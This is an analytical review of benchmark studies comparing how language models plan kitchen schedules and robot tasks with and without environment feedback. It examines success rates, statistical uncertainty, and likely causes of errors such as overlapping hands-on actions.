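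Larger differences are much less likely to be due to chance. The best reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 41 of the 65 tasks with time constraints, which gives an interval from 51% to 74%. That is far above the range compatible with GPT-4o's result, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the oracle constraints. GPT-5 completed 26 tasks, and its interval, from 29% to 52%, just overlaps with Gemini's. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would give better evidence than the two intervals about which model is stronger.

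These intervals also assume that the tasks are independent, and they aren't, because they share recipes. The 65 tasks contain less information than 65 unrelated ones would, so the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, the standard error can more than triple once it accounts for repeated answers to the same question.

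A common adjustment groups related questions, such as all those about one passage of text. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gives misleading intervals when there is little data. It also doesn't fit Recipe2Plan, because every task combines two recipes and so belongs to two groups. A better estimate would require each task's result, but Wu and colleagues' tables give only averages.

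## How much worse do models do without feedback?

Wu and colleagues ran both the open-loop and closed-loop tests on eight models from 2024. The table gives success rates, with completion rates in brackets.

| Model | Open-loop, no time constraints | Closed-loop, no time constraints | Open-loop, time constraints | Closed-loop, time constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.1% (21.7%) | 90.8% (99.1%) | 1.5% (17.4%) | 21.5% (64.0%) |
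| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% (8.6%) | 80.0% (96.7%) | 0% (8.8%) | 15.4% (57.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.5% (17.2%) | 72.3% (91.2%) | 0% (13.3%) | 7.7% (54.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% (11.3%) | 72.3% (88.8%) | 0% (10.1%) | 13.8% (55.5%) |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0% (6.1%) | 20.0% (66.4%) | 0% (6.6%) | 3.1% (47.5%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5% (13.4%) | 3.1% (51.8%) | 0% (10.3%) | 1.5% (36.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% (7.5%) | 1.5% (26.5%) | 0% (6.3%) | 0% (22.4%) |
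| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% (6.2%) | 0% (9.7%) | 0% (6.6%) | 0% (10.3%) |

When tasks had no time constraints, GPT-4o completed 2 open-loop (without feedback) and 59 closed-loop (with feedback). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B completed none open-loop and 52 closed-loop. Five of the eight models completed no tasks open-loop, and the other three completed one or two each. All of these models are now old, and the reasoning models of 2025 did far better without feedback.

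Feedback did little to help the weakest models complete tasks. GPT-4o mini carried out 13% of the actions without feedback and 52% with it, but completed only one more task. A model has to recover from every error to complete a task, and the small models usually failed to recover from at least one.

With time constraints, GPT-4o completed 1 task open-loop and 14 closed-loop, a gain of 20 percentage points, compared with 88 without time constraints. A missed deadline ends the run, so the model can't use feedback to recover from it. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the oracle constraints in the closed-loop test, it completed 27.7% of the tasks and missed a deadline in about 70%, which accounts for nearly all of its failures. They then told it to stop hurrying and finish the recipes one by one, and its success rate rose to 49.2%, a gain about as large as the one from feedback.

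GPT-4o's two open-loop successes were also slower on average than its closed-loop ones. Their relative efficiency averaged about 45%, compared with about 80% for the closed-loop successes (a combined score of 72.2% divided by a success rate of 90.8%). Two schedules are too few to say much about its usual open-loop speed, since one could have nearly matched the reference plan while the other did one job at a time.

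### What else differs between the two tests

The open-loop and closed-loop models also differ in how much they can write. The open-loop model has to fit its plan and schedule into a single answer of at most 2,048 tokens. The closed-loop model makes a separate call for each action, with a limit of 512 tokens per call, so it can write more than 13,000 tokens during an average task, over six times as much.

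The closed-loop model can also replace up to ten rejected actions, which alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose a model has an 87.5% chance of choosing a valid action at each step, whatever came before. It would write a 26-action schedule without errors about 3% of the time, which matches GPT-4o's open-loop success rate. It would also get through about 26% of the schedule before its first error, close to GPT-4o's completion rate of 21.7%. If it could replace rejected actions, it would need about four replacements per task and would complete most tasks.

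Real errors aren't independent like this, since a model that misreads a recipe may make the same mistake several times. But the example shows that success rates of 3% and 91% don't require a large difference in how well a model chooses individual actions.

The environment's clock also stops the closed-loop model from starting one hands-on action during another. An open-loop model has to avoid these overlaps by working out each start time correctly. Wu and colleagues report that many of the open-loop schedules contained overlaps.

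Feedback can also correct wrong guesses about the unwritten rules. In the closed-loop test without time constraints, oracle constraints helped GPT-4o complete only three more tasks, raising its success rate from 90.8% to 95.4%. GPT-4o did almost as well with its own guesses when the environment could correct them. Wu and colleagues didn't run the older models open-loop with oracle constraints, so it's unknown how much of the 88-point gap came from wrong guesses.

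### Seeing the kitchen after every step

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) compared planning without feedback (open-loop) and with feedback (closed-loop) in a simulated kitchen where an agent makes sandwiches, burgers and soup. A plan is a sequence of small steps, such as moving to a table or stacking cheese on a bun, which the agent takes one at a time. The steps have no start times, so a plan can't have the agent do two hands-on jobs at once.

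The benchmark has two sets of 100 tasks, each combining ten cooking goals with ten randomly arranged kitchens. In the synchronous set, any meat is already cooked. In the asynchronous set, food has to cook, fry or boil, and the agent should do something else in the meantime. An attempt succeeds if the agent reaches the goal within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

The table shows the success rates of three methods. In the first, the model writes the whole plan directly. In the second, it also writes the whole plan in advance, but before each action it describes the expected state of the kitchen. In the third, ReAct, the model sees the actual state after each action and then chooses the next action.

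| Model | Direct, synchronous | Written reasoning, synchronous | ReAct, synchronous | Direct, asynchronous | Written reasoning, asynchronous | ReAct, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 47% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 10% | 11% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the synchronous tasks, GPT-4o gained 10 points when it wrote down the state it expected, and another 33 when it was also shown the actual state. GPT-4o mini got almost all of its improvement from this written reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with feedback than with written reasoning, because it worked toward the goal of the example in its prompt instead of the goal it was given. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the long prompt caused this error.

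The asynchronous tasks are harder, but they are also longer. Their shortest possible solutions take 19 to 82 steps, compared with 10 to 63 for the synchronous tasks. Three asynchronous tasks each repeat a synchronous one with an extra ingredient that needs cooking or frying. With feedback, GPT-4o completed 77% of the synchronous versions and 30% of the asynchronous ones. The extra ingredient adds 11 to 13 steps to each task, so even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cooking delay from that of length.

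GPT-4o often failed to use the feedback it received. About half of its failures on asynchronous tasks came mainly from breaking the rule that a station, such as a stove or a cutting board, can hold only one item. It also repeated the same steps more often in failed asynchronous runs than in failed synchronous ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues think the model didn't learn how to recover from a mistake because the only worked example in the prompt showed a perfect run. After an error, it continued much as a planner that gets no feedback would. A better prompt might have raised the 11% success rate.

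### Errors that stop a robot and errors that don't

In Recipe2Plan and Robotouille, the closed-loop models start from scratch, so even their first step may differ from that of the open-loop models. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving both planners the same initial plan. The paper uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to plan for a robot arm that moves objects into a basket or onto a plate.

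Each task has rules about order. For example, the blue box may go into the basket only after the red and brown ones. The model writes a list of objects to pick up and the coordinates at which to place them. A separate program turns each item into an arm movement and blocks any movement that would cause a collision. Nothing in the scene moves unless the robot moves it.

The open-loop planner's list of actions runs as written. The basic closed-loop planner starts with the same list and can rewrite it once if an action fails. Wang and colleagues tested both with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on four tasks, running 50 trials with different starting positions for each of the 12 combinations of model and task. They also tested a closed-loop planner that could revise its plan after every two actions. The table shows averages over the 12 combinations, calculated from their detailed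 results.

| Planner | All objects in place | All rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 42% | 67% | 25% |
| One revision after a failed action | 64% | 66% | 40% |
| Revision every two actions | 73% | 71% | 55% |

With a single revision, the robot placed all the objects more often in all 12 combinations, and seven of the increases were statistically significant. The share of plans that followed the rules rose in one combination and fell in three, but none of those changes was significant. For example, on a task that involved sorting fruit from other objects, feedback raised GPT-4.1 mini's share of trials with every object in place from 69% to 96%, but the share that also followed the rules stayed at about 9%.

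Wang and colleagues explain that a planner with only one chance to revise can't correct most logical errors. The trigger for revision probably matters too. A badly placed object causes a collision, which stops the robot and prompts the model to revise its plan. Putting the blue box in too early doesn't stop the robot, so nothing prompts the model to revise the order.

Letting models revise their plans every two actions, even when nothing had failed, raised the share of plans that followed the rules only from 67% to 71% on average. Most of the gain came from Gemini 2.5 Flash on a fruit salad task, where the share rose from 32% to 74%.

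Wang and colleagues conclude that how often the planner revises doesn't matter much, because few of the differences were significant. This seems too cautious, since the planner that revised every two actions had the best overall success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations. With 50 trials each, a real improvement can easily fail to reach significance.

The information the model saw when it revised its plan mattered more. By default, the closed-loop planners received their previous plan and a note of which actions had succeeded or failed. Wang and colleagues also ran versions that saw only the current scene and planned from scratch each time. Planners with the extra information completed more tasks in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28 points in those 21. Without it, some planners that had worked reasonably well completed no tasks.

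### When both planners can try again

An open-loop planner that writes one plan can't retry, whereas closed-loop planners usually can. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of planner repeated attempts. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 102 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The model had 180 seconds for each problem, and the prompt stated all the rules in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems.

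The direct planner wrote a complete plan, and a program checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again with no information about the error or its earlier attempt. The step-by-step planner chose one move at a time, received the resulting arrangement of blocks, and could go back to the start at any point.

The direct planner solved 65 problems and the step-by-step planner solved 68. Göbel and colleagues ran each problem only once per method, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The step-by-step planner used about 255,000 tokens per solved problem, compared with 45,000 for the direct planner. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved 87 problems.

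Retries helped the direct planner less than one might infer from these numbers. It usually solved a problem within two attempts, while its failures typically came after about 15, so more attempts at the same problem rarely worked. The step-by-step planner also stopped early on six problems that it classified as impossible, four of which the direct planner solved.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback. Software tests show that something is wrong and often where, which may be why language models that write and run code benefit so much from feedback. In Blocksworld, the environment only confirms that a move is legal and shows the new arrangement, so the model has to judge for itself whether it is closer to the goal. Göbel and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suggest that the environment's replies also include an estimate of the remaining distance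 to the goal.

Recipe2Plan's feedback also consists mostly of whether an action is allowed and what the kitchen looks like now, yet GPT-4o gained 88 points from it. The same explanation may still fit both results. A recipe lists every required step, so without time constraints almost any valid action brings the cook closer to finishing. In Blocksworld, a legal move can take the blocks further from the goal, so knowing that a move was legal is little help in judging progress.

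The gain may also have been small because the model was familiar with Blocksworld, which appears often in textbooks and online. Both versions of the model usually found shorter plans than Fast Downward did, even when that program spent its remaining time looking for shorter ones. Göbel and colleagues think Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been recalling patterns from its training data. If so, feedback would add little on the problems it already knew how to solve and might not help with the others.

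### Does a plan help a model that can see?

These comparisons add feedback to an open-loop plan. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Recipe2Plan's) instead gave a plan written in advance to a model that already received feedback. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, controlled a simulated robot arm, looking at new camera images between movements. *Embo-Harness* ran 20 tasks three times each, for 60 runs per setup.

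In the version with a separate planning step, an extra call to the model first divided the task into subtasks, which the model then carried out in order. This version succeeded in 37 of 60 runs, compared with 39 without the extra call, and took 16.5 minutes on average instead of 13.9. Two runs is too small a difference to be meaningful, but the separate planning step clearly didn't produce a large improvement. The model could still plan as it went along without the extra call, so the experiment doesn't show that planning is useless.

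Changes to what the model could see had much larger effects. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist, which left only one view from outside, cut the success rate from 65% to 30%. Increasing the image resolution from 224 × 126 to 640 × 360 pixels raised the rate from 65% to 83%. The robot often failed because it misjudged where an object was, which a plan can't correct.

The model didn't need feedback after every action, however. When it could issue several actions at once without seeing the results in between, its success rate rose from 83% to 90%, and the average time fell from 14.6 to 10.5 minutes. It used these open-loop sequences about 30% of the time, averaging three actions each. A typical sequence was to approach an object, grasp it and pull back. The gain of four successful runs out of 60 may be chance, but the reduction in time is large.

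Success fell from 58% to 52% when the model had to choose its next movement while the current one was still under way, which required it to anticipate where the arm would be. The team reports that the model concentrated on the immediate movement instead. They tried these changes one after another on the same 20 tasks and kept the best setting each time, so the final success rates are probably somewhat too high. On the benchmark's full set of 120 tasks, the finished system succeeded 83% of the time.

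### Which feedback helped most?

Feedback helped most when it exposed a mistake immediately and the model could still correct it. In Recipe2Plan without time constraints, for example, the environment rejected an invalid action before it had any effect. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues' robot couldn't place an object, the model received an error message identifying the failed action.

Feedback helped much less with mistakes that the environment didn't report. The robot arm could break the rules about order without warning. In SIMMER, feedback almost eliminated GPT-5.4's immediate failures but not its latent ones, such as contaminated salad. A model that learns only whether each action is possible may produce a plan that can be carried out in full but has a bad result.

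Feedback also helped less when it came too late, as with the missed deadlines in Recipe2Plan. Wu and colleagues added a list of all the actions that could start next. GPT-4o chose invalid actions less often, but its success rate barely changed. The list might include heating the oil, for example, without showing that the paste wouldn't be ready in time. The model would still have to look ahead to avoid that mistake.

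Information about the current state helped most when the model couldn't reliably work out that state itself. GPT-4o gained a lot from seeing the actual kitchen in Robotouille, and GPT-6 Astra gained a lot from sharper images. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained little in Blocksworld, where it had exact rules and could have calculated every arrangement itself.

Of these comparisons, only the Blocksworld study gave the planner without feedback repeated attempts, which may partly explain why its gap was so small. Repeated attempts would probably not have closed the gap in Recipe2Plan. If GPT-4o had a 3.1% chance of writing a valid schedule on each attempt, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one valid schedule about 38% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because some tasks are harder than others and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. With feedback, GPT-4o completed 91% of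 the tasks, and it could replace individual actions while keeping those that had worked.

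## Why do the plans overlap actions that one agent cannot do together?

Wu and colleagues report that many of the open-loop schedules failed because they had the cook doing two continuous actions at once. They don't say how many, and they chart errors by type only for their closed-loop runs. Their environment outputs the rule behind each rejection, so anyone should be able to get the count by rerunning the released code.

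The paper includes a sample of the feedback from a later experiment, in which a program checked complete schedules. The sample lists three pairs of clashing continuous actions for two recipes, cobbler and pancakes. Both actions in each pair come from the same recipe, so the cook is not confusing two dishes. In one pair, the cook also starts a step before its prerequisite has finished. A single badly timed step can therefore break two rules, and a count of overlaps would depend on which rule the program checks first. The sample also contains a message for schedules without errors, so it is probably a template, and it can't show how common overlaps are.

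*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) counted overlaps in a similar test. The prompt stated every duration, dependency, deadline and pair of tasks that must not overlap, and models wrote a complete schedule in one answer. The schedule only had to be valid, not fast. In one sample problem with 12 tasks, nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs must not overlap, which is similar to the constraints on a cook whose work is mostly hands-on.

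Forbidden overlaps made up 48.4% of the errors of xAI's Grok 4 and 45.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but only 10.2% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o mostly started tasks before their prerequisites had finished. These percentages seem to include errors on 8,000 problems that had only dependencies, where forbidden overlaps were impossible. If so, overlaps caused nearly 30% of GPT-4o's failures on the other 4,000 problems. The prompt named the forbidden pairs, so misreading a recipe can't be the only cause of these overlaps.

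### A valid schedule was within easy reach

Without time constraints, there is always a slow but valid schedule. The cook can make one dish and then the other, following the printed steps one at a time. In the five recipes that Wu and colleagues print in full, no step depends on a later one, and each recipe includes its own step for preheating the oven.

Writing this schedule requires no search and no knowledge of which actions are autonomous. It only requires keeping a running total of about 26 durations, which comes to roughly two and a half hours. GPT-4o still failed 63 of the 65 tasks, and the difficulty of finding a valid schedule can't explain those failures. They occurred while it was attempting the fast schedule that the prompt asked for.

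Time constraints remove this guarantee. In printed order, the cook making the baked potato preheats the oven until minute 10, pierces the potato until 12, bakes it until 17 and melts the butter until 18. Cutting the pattern then takes until minute 28, so the butter stands for ten minutes when the limit is two. Melting the butter after the cutting fixes this and still gives a 29-minute schedule with one action at a time. So the planner has to notice the problem and change the order, but it doesn't have to run any actions in parallel.

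Doing the actions one at a time wouldn't work in some recipes. Suppose pasta and sauce each take eight minutes to heat, and the cook must combine them within two minutes of either being ready. If the cook heats one after the other, the first will sit for eight minutes before the second is ready. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of their 65 tasks have a valid one-at-a-time schedule under the time constraints.

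Several mistakes could lead a model to overlap incompatible actions when it tries to plan a fast schedule. Wu and colleagues ran experiments relevant to three of these mistakes, but they gave the eight older models feedback in all of these experiments.

| Possible cause of the overlaps | What Wu and colleagues changed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistakes hands-on actions for autonomous ones | gave the model the correct rules | closed-loop only |
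| The model loses track of time | nothing | inference |
| The model tries too hard to save time | told the model to put feasibility first | closed-loop only |
| The model doesn't look far enough ahead | listed the actions that could start next | closed-loop only |
| The prompt or the output limit is at fault | nothing | inference |

### Mistaking hands-on actions for autonomous ones

Wu and colleagues scored each model's guesses about the unwritten rules against the annotators' labels. Precision is the share of the actions a model called autonomous that the annotators also called autonomous, and recall is the share of the autonomous actions that the model found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. GPT-4o had an F1 of 76% for autonomous actions, compared with 91% for dependencies and 90% for equipment.

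Precision matters more than recall for overlaps, because clashes come from hands-on actions that a model has labelled as autonomous. GPT-4o's precision was 79%, so about one in five of the actions it labelled as autonomous were hands-on. An average task has 6.8 autonomous actions, which implies about 1.3 hands-on actions mislabelled as autonomous per task. The table gives this estimate for each model, along with its open-loop completion rate without time constraints.

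| Model | Precision | Recall | Hands-on actions called autonomous, per task | Open-loop completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 88% | 40% | 0.4 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 68% | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 73% | 1.3 | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 81% | 1.8 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 74% | 2.1 | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 58% | 2.3 | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 82% | 2.6 | 13.4% |
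| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 58% | 3.8 | 6.2% |

If wrong labels caused most of the failures, the models with the fewest wrong labels should have had the highest completion rates. Gemini-1.5-Pro had by far the fewest but the lowest completion rate. It also did badly with feedback, so it may have had an unrelated problem, but the other seven models show no clear relationship between wrong labels and completion rate either.

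GPT-4o's wrong labels were also too few to explain all its failures. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, they would affect about 65% of the recipes, and roughly 8 of the 65 tasks would combine two unaffected recipes. GPT-4o completed two tasks, so it must have failed some for other reasons, such as the one in ten dependencies that it missed, or clashes between actions it had correctly labelled as hands-on.

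Wu and colleagues conclude that guessing the unwritten rules isn't the bottleneck, because giving the models the correct rules hardly helped in the closed-loop test. Without time constraints, GPT-4o completed only three more tasks when given the rules, the success rates of Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B didn't change, and Gemini-1.5-Pro's fell from 20.0% to 16.9%.

But a wrong label does almost no harm in a closed-loop run. Suppose GPT-4o labels a two-minute stir-fry as autonomous and starts it at minute 40. The environment carries out the action, reports that a continuous action has succeeded, and moves the clock to minute 42. The model then chooses its next action for minute 42, so the actions don't overlap and the model uses none of its ten revisions. In an open-loop schedule, the same wrong label would put the next action at minute 40, and the schedule would fail. We can therefore learn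 little from the closed-loop experiment about how much damage wrong labels did to the open-loop schedules.

The reasoning models were given the correct rules in their open-loop runs, but the best of them still failed about 40% of the tasks, so correct rules don't guarantee a valid schedule. Wu and colleagues didn't also run these models with rules the models had guessed themselves, so we don't know how much the correct rules help in open-loop planning.

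### Losing track of time

Each entry in a Recipe2Plan schedule gives a start time and a duration, but no end time. Before adding a hands-on action, the model has to find the most recent hands-on entry and calculate when it ends. That may not be the previous entry, which could be an oven heating for another ten minutes while the cook is free. If the cook has paused a job to do something else, the model also has to track how much of that job remains.

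In a closed-loop environment, the clock and status reports give the model most of what it needs to track the time and which actions are still in progress, but an open-loop planner has to work this out from its own text.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 3 Flash had to find the shortest time for making scrambled eggs. The pan is hot and buttered after 5 minutes and 10 seconds, but the eggs aren't cracked and whisked until minute 6. The model listed all six dependencies correctly, but its total was 50 seconds too short. That total fits a schedule that pours the eggs as soon as the butter is in, while they are still being whisked. This task allows any number of actions at once, but if one cook did everything, the same mistake would also make actions overlap.

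Models may also overlap actions because they underestimate how long each one takes. In *ConstraintBench* (2026), a test in which models solve optimisation problems directly, the models systematically gave tasks fewer time periods than they needed. A planner that makes this mistake will start the next task before the previous one has finished.

Indirect evidence also suggests that writing down the current state helps. When Lu, Zhang and Zhang told GPT-5.4 to track the state of their simulated kitchen while planning, its immediate failures fell by more than half, without any feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' own kitchen tasks, four newer models that wrote schedules directly solved only 28.8% of the tasks with heavily shared stations. The team attributes this to the models having to track capacity themselves.

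In *ParaCook*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this difference. Models wrote complete plans for up to three cooks in a simulated kitchen, including every walk between workstations and every item the cooks picked up or put down. GPT-5 did best of the five models, succeeding in 65% of cases, while people never failed. On abstract versions of the tasks, where models only had to decide who should do what and when, the top models came within 1% to 7% of the optimum. So the models were good at finding efficient arrangements and much worse at keeping a detailed plan consistent. But the kitchen version is also longer and has more rules, so the gap can't all be due to trouble keeping track of details.

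GPT-4o's open-loop completion rate in Recipe2Plan was 21.7%, or five or six actions in an average task, which suggests that accumulated timing errors weren't its main problem. If the program stops at the first error, that error usually came near the start, before much timing error could accumulate. A wrong idea about what the cook can do at once would cause such early errors more easily. This argument fails if the program skips invalid actions, because an early error and several late ones could then give the same score.

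### Pressure to save time

The open-loop prompt contains four requests to save time, one statement of the no-overlap rule, and two instructions to respect the constraints. A model that gives too much weight to saving time may try to fill every gap in the schedule and add actions when the agent is already busy.

GPT-4o did better when Wu and colleagues told it to finish the recipes one by one, which is evidence that speed matters. In a closed-loop run with the correct rules and with time constraints, its completion rate rose from 60.6% to 85.7%, and its success rate also rose. Wu and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for feasibility.

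However, besides changing the priority, the new prompt removed the 100-word limit on each of the model's thoughts and allowed the model to revise its first reading of the recipe. The printed template has space for only one recipe, so GPT-4o may also have planned each dish separately, which would halve the length of the schedule it had to keep in order. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gain.

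This run also provides little evidence about overlaps, because nearly all of GPT-4o's closed-loop failures under time constraints were missed deadlines. Wu and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that it often broke dependencies while trying to do several things at once. Broken dependencies were the most common cause of invalid actions, even though the prompt stated every dependency. This fits the idea that pursuing speed causes errors in general. An open-loop prompt asking for a slow schedule would test whether pursuing speed causes overlaps, but Wu and colleagues don't report one.

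R-ConstraintBench is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Jain and Wetter's synthetic problems require only a feasible schedule, and overlaps still caused almost half of the errors of two strong models. But the deadlines in those problems also create some time pressure, since a schedule that does one task at a time may miss them.

### Looking too little ahead

Wu and colleagues say the main weakness of the models they tested is poor global planning. Global planning means considering how an action affects the rest of the schedule, not just whether it is possible now. Their main example combines making vada, a fried Indian snack, with making a radish dish.

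GPT-4o started heating the oil at the beginning, so the frying had to begin by minute 10, at least 14 minutes before the paste could be ready. The environment accepted the action because heating oil has no prerequisites, and the mistake became apparent only when the deadline passed.

To avoid this, a planner has to work backwards from the frying. If the cook puts the oil on at minute 16, it is ready at minute 21, and the frying can start at minute 24 with two minutes to spare. The reference plan similarly heats the oil when the paste is nearly finished.

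GPT-4o needed this much foresight only to complete the task quickly. In the printed order, the cook works on the paste until minute 19, heats the oil until minute 24, shapes the paste until minute 29 and starts frying exactly five minutes after the oil is ready, which the constraint allows. The remaining vada steps follow without delay and end at minute 49. The time constraints in the radish recipe all link consecutive steps, so the printed order satisfies them too, and both dishes are ready after 114 minutes.

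The vada run failed because it missed a deadline, and none of its hands-on jobs overlapped. Heating oil leaves the cook free, so GPT-4o was right to prepare the paste at the same time. Poor global planning explains missed deadlines well, but it explains overlaps less well, because whether two hands-on jobs clash depends only on their start times and durations, which a planner can check without looking ahead.

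The experiment with hints has the same limitation. Giving GPT-4o a list of the actions that could start next barely changed its success rate or combined score, with or without time constraints. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4o can't plan globally. But without time constraints, GPT-4o had already completed 95.4% of the tasks with the correct rules, so the hints could hardly improve its success rate. With time constraints, the result shows that knowing which actions are possible doesn't prevent missed deadlines.

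Without deadlines, poor global planning mostly makes the schedule longer. In another of the closed-loop examples, GPT-4o made tacos and s'more bars and started the wrong autonomous actions first. The cook had nothing left to do during the last two actions, and the meal took longer than in the reference plan. Some overlaps may occur because a planner that has left too much work for the end schedules two jobs at once to keep the total time short, but nobody has shown that this happened.

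### Faults in the test

The prompts may have contained the preprint's faulty demonstration, whose list leaves out the last step of a recipe. A model that copied this mistake would fail the task but still complete nearly all of the task's actions. GPT-4o completed only 21.7% of them, so a missing last step can't have been its main problem.

Even the corrected demonstration may encourage overlaps. Its list contains several groups of entries with the same start time, including three entries at minute 0. These groups are valid because at most one entry in each is hands-on, but the list doesn't mark which, so a model has to look that up in the recipe descriptions above. If it copies only the pattern of grouped start times, it will produce overlaps. This is speculation, and the prose plan in the demonstration does explain that preheating leaves the cook free.

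The limit of 2,048 tokens probably doesn't cause the overlaps either. The demonstration's prose plan is a little over 200 words long, far less than the limit allows. A model that wrote too long a plan would run out of space before finishing its list, but that would leave the schedule incomplete, not make the entries it did write overlap. The limit could still matter if it left the model too little room to check its schedule.

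The earlier answer, in which the model states the unwritten rules, has a much tighter limit of 128 tokens. This could have cut off some lists of rules, but GPT-4o's F1 scores of about 90% for dependencies and equipment suggest that it rarely did.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The first step needs only the saved outputs. For every overlap in an open-loop schedule, a researcher could check how the model labeled the two actions before it started planning. If it labeled one of them autonomous, the overlap follows from that wrong label. If it labeled both hands-on, it had the information to avoid the overlap, so the cause must be poor tracking of the schedule, too little reasoning or the prompt.

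New runs could then change one thing at a time. They should all use the corrected demonstration and be open-loop without time constraints, because every task has a simple valid schedule in that version.

| Change to the open-loop test | If success rises sharply, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Give the model the correct rules | wrong labels |
| Let the model choose the order and have a program calculate the start times | losing track of time |
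| Ask for any valid schedule, with no mention of speed | pressure to save time |
| Raise the output limit to 16,000 tokens | too little room to check the schedule |

The program in the second row must use the model's own labels. With the correct labels, it would delay every clashing job, as the closed-loop clock does, and would hide wrong labels as well as arithmetic errors.

Another run could tell the model to do one thing at a time. Wrong labels and haste can't cause an overlap in such a schedule, so any failure would come from adding up the times, leaving out steps or writing them in the wrong format. If GPT-4o completed nearly every task this way, that would rule out simple arithmetic as the cause, though it might still struggle to keep track of several things at once.

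The causes probably interact, so it would also help to test the changes together. For example, a model that has wrong labels and loses track of time might improve little with only correct rules or only a program that keeps the time, but could solve most tasks with both. Testing every combination of the four changes takes 16 runs of 65 tasks, or 1,040 answers per model. This would cost far less to run than the closed-loop test, which makes a separate call for every action. Small effects would still be hard to detect with 65 tasks, but a large one would be clear. If a change raised GPT-4o's result from 2 completed tasks to 12, the 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates would no longer overlap.

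## Do reasoning models succeed without feedback?

A planner that drafts a schedule, finds a clash and starts again before answering needs less correction from the environment. GPT-4o had little room to do this because its whole answer had to fit into 2,048 tokens. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length before answering, and that working can include several drafts of the same schedule.

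Wu and colleagues tested seven of these models in an experiment that appears in the published version of their paper but not in the March 2025 preprint. The models wrote complete schedules for the same 65 tasks, without feedback (open-loop) and with the annotators' correct rules in the prompt (oracle constraints). In the table, "free" means without time constraints and "timed" means with them.

| Model | Success, free | Completion, free | Success, timed | Completion, timed | Tasks completed, free → timed |
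|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 77.1% | 63.1% | 80.5% | 38 → 41 |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 65.7% | 40.0% | 68.7% | 21 → 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4% | 62.8% | 36.9% | 57.2% | 23 → 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 46.2% | 12 → 17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 45.0% | 26.2% | 46.0% | 11 → 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21.5% | 42.7% | 20.0% | 40.9% | 14 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 36.7% | 16.9% | 34.7% | 10 → 11 |

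Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 60% of the tasks, and every other model failed most of them. (DeepSeek-R1's 18.8% matches 12 tasks out of 64 and no whole number out of 65, so one task seems to be missing from that run.)

A modest improvement in how well a model chooses each action could produce the jump from GPT-4o's 3.1%. If errors were independent, raising the chance that each action is valid from 87.5% to 98% would increase the share of 26-action schedules with no errors from about 3% to 59%.

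The stronger models also got further before failing. A completed task counts as 100% in the completion rate, so the average for failed tasks can be calculated from the table. Without time constraints, GPT-5 carried out about 49% of the actions in the tasks it failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and DeepSeek-R1 24%, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. If the program stops at the first invalid action, GPT-5's failed schedules were valid for about half their length on average.

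### Why these models only took the open-loop test

Wu and colleagues say that closed-loop planning was impractical for these models because the models write long sequences to verify the constraints. An average task takes at least 26 calls in the closed-loop test, and a model may repeat its whole check on each one. If each check took 5,000 tokens, a single task would take 130,000. They don't report token counts or costs, so it's hard to judge how impractical the test was.

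The paper lists exact versions for the eight older models but not for the seven newer ones, and it doesn't specify whether the 2,048-token limit still applied. If it did, and if it included the models' reasoning, it would have cut off many answers. The paper also doesn't specify whether Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 used their optional extended reasoning phase. Their low scores may be partly due to running without it.

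The main tests therefore covered the following conditions:

| Models | Open-loop, own guesses | Open-loop, correct rules | Closed-loop, own guesses | Closed-loop, correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older models | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Seven reasoning models | no | yes | no | no |

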